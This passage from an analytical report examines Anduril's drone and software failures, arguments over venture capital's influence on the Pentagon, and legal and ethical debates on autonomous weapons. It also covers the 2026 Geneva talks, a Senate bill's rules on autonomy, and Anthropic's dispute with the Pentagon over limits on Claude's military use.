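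The Army later used NGC2 in a series of exercises with two infantry divisions. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* now calls the system "ready to scale", but this is a customer praising its own program, not an independent security audit. Still, the Army found the flaws early, in a prototype, and kept testing after the repairs. Of all the reported problems, this one best fits Anduril's account of how the company works.

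### Ukraine and Iran

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and one said Anduril had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming would affect flight plans. Anduril answered that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. It redesigned the aircraft as the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, and says the new model solved the earlier problems.

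The evidence on Altius, a drone that can carry a warhead, is contradictory. About 100 went to Ukraine in 2023. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* says the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost communications and failed to hit their targets. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". That month Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more to Ukraine, and it later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them.

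Both accounts could be true. The navy may have had a newer version, and jamming over the Black Sea may be weaker than at the front. Luckey's figure doesn't help much, because it leaves out the drones that missed, and a few hits on expensive air-defense systems could account for most of it. The Ukrainian armed forces refused to discuss the matter with Reuters, citing secrecy laws.

Some critics point out that 96% of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. Western companies therefore supplied few of them, but the reason could be price or production capacity as easily as quality.

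Anduril also said in its reply that electronic warfare had cut the hit rate of many drones in Ukraine to between 10% and 15%, but did not say whether its own were among them. At that rate an army uses seven to ten drones for each hit, so hitting a target with $50,000 drones costs $350,000 to $500,000. When Lux and others compare cheap drones with expensive missiles, they need to account for hit rates as well as prices.

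Ghost and Altius had trouble with jamming, which is neither a mechanical fault nor quite a fault in autonomy. They were vulnerable partly because they depended on outside signals, so their failures add to the pressure for more autonomy.

There seems to be no public account of how Anduril's weapons performed in the Iran war, which began before most of the industry's newer systems were available.

### Is frequent failure a good sign?

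"We do fail… a lot," Anduril told the Journal, describing failure as a consequence of testing constantly and improving quickly. In its longer reply, it said more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. The company is right that engineers whose tests never fail probably aren't trying anything difficult. Judging companies by their number of crashes would also penalize those that test most.

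The defense works well for Fury and the NGC2 prototype, but it is weaker for Altius, which soldiers already depend on. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and had been sending it to Ukraine for two years when the two drones crashed in Florida. The Air Force may have been trying something new there, such as a different way of releasing the drone from an aircraft, but neither it nor Anduril has said so.

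Anduril argues that "an 85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. This was reasonable for Ukraine in 2022, since no American test range could fully reproduce Russian jamming and the alternative might have been no drone at all. But soldiers can plan around a 15% failure rate only if they know about it. If the weapon actually fails 85% of the time, they may rely on it in an attack and lose.

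Schimpf told Semafor that this "is what happens when you disrupt an industry", and that established contractors were trying to knock Anduril down. Those contractors do have a motive to leak bad news, but the evidence on the Altius crashes came from an Air Force test summary, and the warning about the boats came from sailors.

If Anduril is learning from its failures, each version of a product should fail less often than the one before. The company could show this by publishing the number of flights and failures for each version, but it has mostly published flight hours. It reports more than 2,000 hours for Altius and more than 1,200 for Ghost X, the latter flown by 13 Army units in a year. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril also says that a brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise than units without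 it, but it doesn't explain how effectiveness was measured.

A few successful flights are weak evidence that a drone is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one flight in 20, a buyer would need 59 flights in a row without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Changing the design partway through weakens the evidence from the earlier flights, and Anduril changes its designs often.

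### Errors in identifying targets

None of these failures involved a machine attacking the wrong target, the error that most worries critics of autonomous weapons. That is only mildly reassuring, because there is hardly any public data on how often Lattice mistakes one kind of object for another. Anduril's guides list the labels the software can display but give no error rates for them.

Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose a tower detects 1,000 birds and one hostile drone in a day, and classifies each object correctly 99% of the time. It will probably flag the drone along with about ten birds, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Sending an interceptor after a bird wastes money. The same arithmetic applies when the harmless objects are people or civilian aircraft, where a false alarm can kill someone if nobody checks it.

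Testing for rare errors is also slow. Showing with 95% confidence that software misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000 takes about 3,000 identifications without a mistake. Testers can run that many more cheaply on recorded sensor data than in live trials, but the recordings would have to resemble battlefield conditions, including bad weather, nearby civilians and an enemy trying to fool the sensors.

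## What scholars, soldiers, campaigners and governments say about the risks

Outsiders have little data on how often Anduril's systems make mistakes, so its critics mostly argue from investors' incentives, combat experience and the law of war. Most criticize Anduril or venture-backed defense in general and don't mention Lux.

### How fund economics could change the military

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who objects to the "virtuous" message of defense investors, argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) that venture funds reshape the armed forces that buy from their companies. She names Lux twice, as a backer of Anduril and as a signatory of an open letter.

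Schwarz starts from venture funds' need for a few very large successes within about ten years. In other industries, a fund can often cash out by selling a startup to a larger firm. But a prime contractor usually pays a multiple of only one or two for a defense startup, compared with 10 or 15 in software, because its share price suffers if it pays a higher multiple than its own. A defense startup must therefore grow perhaps 50- to 100-fold and go public. The Pentagon traditionally bought too slowly for that, so Schwarz concludes that the funds had to change how it bought.

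She describes several ways they did so. In June 2023, 13 firms, including Lux, Founders Fund and Anduril itself, wrote to the defense secretary asking for faster modernization and a fund to support startups until they could win large contracts. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying that year. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued the Army in 2016 over a contract it could not compete for, won the case, and later received an $823 million contract. Investors also claimed that war with China was close and the primes were obsolete. A fund can profit from these claims even if no war comes, because it may sell its stake before anyone knows whether they were right.

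In the last step, the military accepts more risk. Schwarz quotes a 2022 Pentagon guide that recommends "fail fast, fail cheap". She also points to the growing use of "other transaction" agreements, which bypass the normal purchasing rules and get less oversight. She fears that this will put flawed weapons into use, leave the Pentagon dependent on a few software suppliers and create an industry that gains from war.

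The letter and the lobbying show that investors sought these changes, but it is harder to show that investors caused them. The Pentagon opened its Silicon Valley office in 2015, two years before Anduril existed, and Schwarz herself lists such programs among the reasons investors returned to defense. The war in Ukraine would have pushed any army toward cheap drones. Some of her evidence is only a resemblance, such as the name of the Army's "10X Platoon", which sounds like venture jargon. Palantir won its lawsuit because the Army had ignored an existing rule, a 1994 law that required it to consider commercial products.

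Schwarz offers no case in which a venture-backed weapon harmed civilians because it was rushed. Her argument would look weaker if startups' weapons passed the same tests as prime contractors' weapons and failed no more often, or if countries with little venture capital loosened their rules just as quickly. The NGC2 prototype is a mixed example, because the Army bought it through an "other transaction" agreement but caught its security flaws early.

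Defenders of startups reply that the primes have bad incentives of their own, and independent evidence supports this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2025 that all 110 F-35s Lockheed Martin delivered the previous year were late, by an average of 238 days. The contracts let Lockheed earn incentive fees on aircraft up to 60 days late. In 2024 RTX, the parent of the missile maker Raytheon, agreed to pay more than $950 million to settle cases that included overcharging the Pentagon and bribing a Qatari official. Lockheed spent about $14 million on lobbying in 2023, far more than Andreessen Horowitz.

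This is a good reason to want competition for the primes. It doesn't address Schwarz's worry about haste, since the Pentagon could buy from startups and still test their weapons slowly. She accepts that defense might benefit from more agility.

### Former officials and political ties

Schwarz cites a count of more than 50 former Pentagon officials working for venture firms. Besides Thomas, Lux has two prominent former officials, James Geurts and Brett McGurk. Geurts ran weapons buying for Special Operations Command and then for the Navy until 2021. McGurk coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House.

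Thomas and McGurk's influence on contracts can only be inferred. In January 2022, Special Operations Command gave Anduril a counter-drone contract worth up to nearly $1 billion. Lux owned part of Anduril, and Thomas had led that command less than three years earlier. No public evidence shows that he had any part in the award, though the connection looks awkward. The law bars retired four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but it lets them advise an investor on what soldiers need, which is a legitimate reason to hire one. McGurk's old job had little to do with buying weapons.

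Anduril's own ties to Trump are more direct. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, Luckey said he gave $9,000 to a pro-Trump group before the 2016 election. He has since hosted fundraisers for Trump. Trae Stephens worked on Trump's defense transition team after that election. In 2025 Trump chose Michael Obadal, an Anduril executive, as under secretary of the Army. Obadal at first planned to keep his Anduril stock, and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged him to sell it. In March 2026 the Army agreed to its contract of up to $20 billion with Anduril.

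An official who owns shares in a supplier has a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it. But that conflict doesn't show that Anduril won the contract through favoritism. Anduril also did well under the Biden administration, when the Air Force picked its Fury over designs from Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the likely civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Both rules require judgment, and critics doubt that a machine can exercise it.

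In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this from experience. In August 2009 he was leading Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They hit two other Rangers, wounding one with a bullet and nearly blinding the other with a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

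He thinks AI could have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would not let it make the decision. His example is a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier can weigh the context while software only compares patterns, and that more data won't change that.

His story also supports the other side, because an experienced soldier with every advantage still chose the wrong target. If a machine made the same mistake half as often, there would be a moral case for using it instead. Ramos thinks AI can never do the job, but similar predictions about AI have often been wrong. Still, nobody has published error rates showing that a machine is already better on a crowded street.

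Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. Much of Anduril's range, including Fury and Ghost Shark, operates there, but Altius, which attacks targets on the ground, is closer to the case he worries about. Mistakes can also happen in the air. In 2003, Raytheon's Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

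The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. In his view, its programmers could not have predicted what it would do, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is meaningless. The usual answer is that a commander who releases a weapon takes responsibility for its known risks, as with artillery. That answer works only if the commander knows the risks. If the manufacturer has measured how often the weapon misidentifies people and told the buyer, a commander who uses it in a village has made a choice that a court can judge. Without that figure, the commander can plausibly say that the mistake was unforeseeable.

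The manufacturer might not pay either, because American courts shield contractors from many lawsuits over equipment built to government-approved specifications. It is less clear how far this protects a company like Anduril, which designs products before the military asks for them.

### Luckey's land mine argument

Luckey gave his best-known reply to such critics on CBS's *60 Minutes* in May 2025. He said there was "no moral high ground" in making a land mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armor, and that the real choice was between "smart weapons and dumb weapons".

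He is right that a mine also attacks without a human decision and is much worse at distinguishing targets than a camera with decent software. An anti-vehicle mine responds to weight, so a bus can set it off. Mines also stay dangerous for decades, while a drone's battery soon runs out. Mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured more than 5,700 people in 2023, and civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known. The comparison is timely because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines.

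But more than 160 countries joined that treaty largely because such mines can't tell a soldier from a child. Luckey's comparison therefore supports limits on indiscriminate weapons, including any that are autonomous. It also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a smart weapon that waits for a person to approve the attack. Armies already have such weapons, so an autonomous weapon needs to do better than them, at least where a radio link is available.

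Luckey added that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene. In the same interview he described the Dive XL submarine on a months-long mission without communicating with anyone. His examples were listening, hiding and following, which are much less worrying than attacking. But if a submarine like that carried weapons, nobody could use the switch while it was out of contact.

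### The border towers

Some people objected to Anduril before it made any weapons. According to Fortune (2024), Luckey first wanted to build headsets for soldiers, but his investors feared competing with Facebook, which had fired him, and told him to work on what mattered most to the country. He turned to projects including the border towers. Mijente, a Latino rights group, campaigned against the towers in 2019 as part of a wider protest against companies that helped the immigration agencies find and deport people.

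This objection was partly to the policy itself, however well the towers worked, and partly that surveillance might push migrants onto deadlier routes. Researchers at the University of Arizona and elsewhere found that, after Boeing built an earlier network of towers in the Arizona desert, migrants' remains turned up more often on remote routes outside the towers' view. Heat and other changes in enforcement make it hard to isolate the effect of any towers. Anduril's towers could also push migrants onto more dangerous routes, although they can also help agents find people who need rescue. Counting the people they detect, as the early trial did, can't show which effect is larger.

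### Public opinion

In late 2020, the polling firm Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos described the weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones that people control. Sixty-one percent of respondents were opposed and 21% were in favor. Among opponents, two-thirds said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

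The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the Ipsos survey, whose question did not mention any military benefit. Mentioning one might have raised support. In experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to accept such weapons when told that they would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. The survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It shows that many people dislike the basic idea, but it doesn't show how they would feel during a war their country might lose.

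### Talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an agreement by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed full negotiations. The members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

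Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night of the talks. Delegates began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By about 2 a.m. the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument" that would contain prohibitions and restrictions, but its legal force was left open. Russia still objected, and by 3:30 delegates had dropped the prohibitions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news reports. Schwarz called the result a "damp squib", while the UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement".

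Løvold thinks countries that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Countries agreed the 1997 mine ban that way, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty would not bind Anduril's main customer, but if Australia or Britain joined, it could restrict what Anduril sells them.

### Rules in Washington

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a 2027 defense bill that would write much of the Pentagon's current directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the terms. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

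Those records would help establish responsibility, because investigators could find out why a machine attacked. A database of failures would also give officials, at least, some of the missing evidence on Altius and Lattice. The requirement for human intervention could be harder to meet. Read strictly, it would rule out Thomas's retaliating machine and any armed submarine that is out of contact for months.

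The bill does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found that the proposals before Congress still left important gaps in civilian protection. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

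The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, starting in late 2027, to advance robotic systems across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could improve training and testing, but it would also be a large customer with a stake in buying more drones. Schwarz worries about this kind of change, although the lessons of Ukraine would explain it just as well.

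### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set its own limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might let a foreign enemy into American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against it.

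Luckey sided with the Pentagon, arguing that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. National policy shouldn't depend on the scruples of whichever company makes the best software, and commanders can't make plans that rely on a tool if its maker may object to how they use it. But if a company declines to sell something for a particular use, the government can still buy elsewhere, and Anthropic's engineers know more than most officials about how often their model fails.

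Luckey's argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that agrees to "any lawful purpose" can't know what uses that will cover in a few years. The Senate bill would write some of the limits into law.
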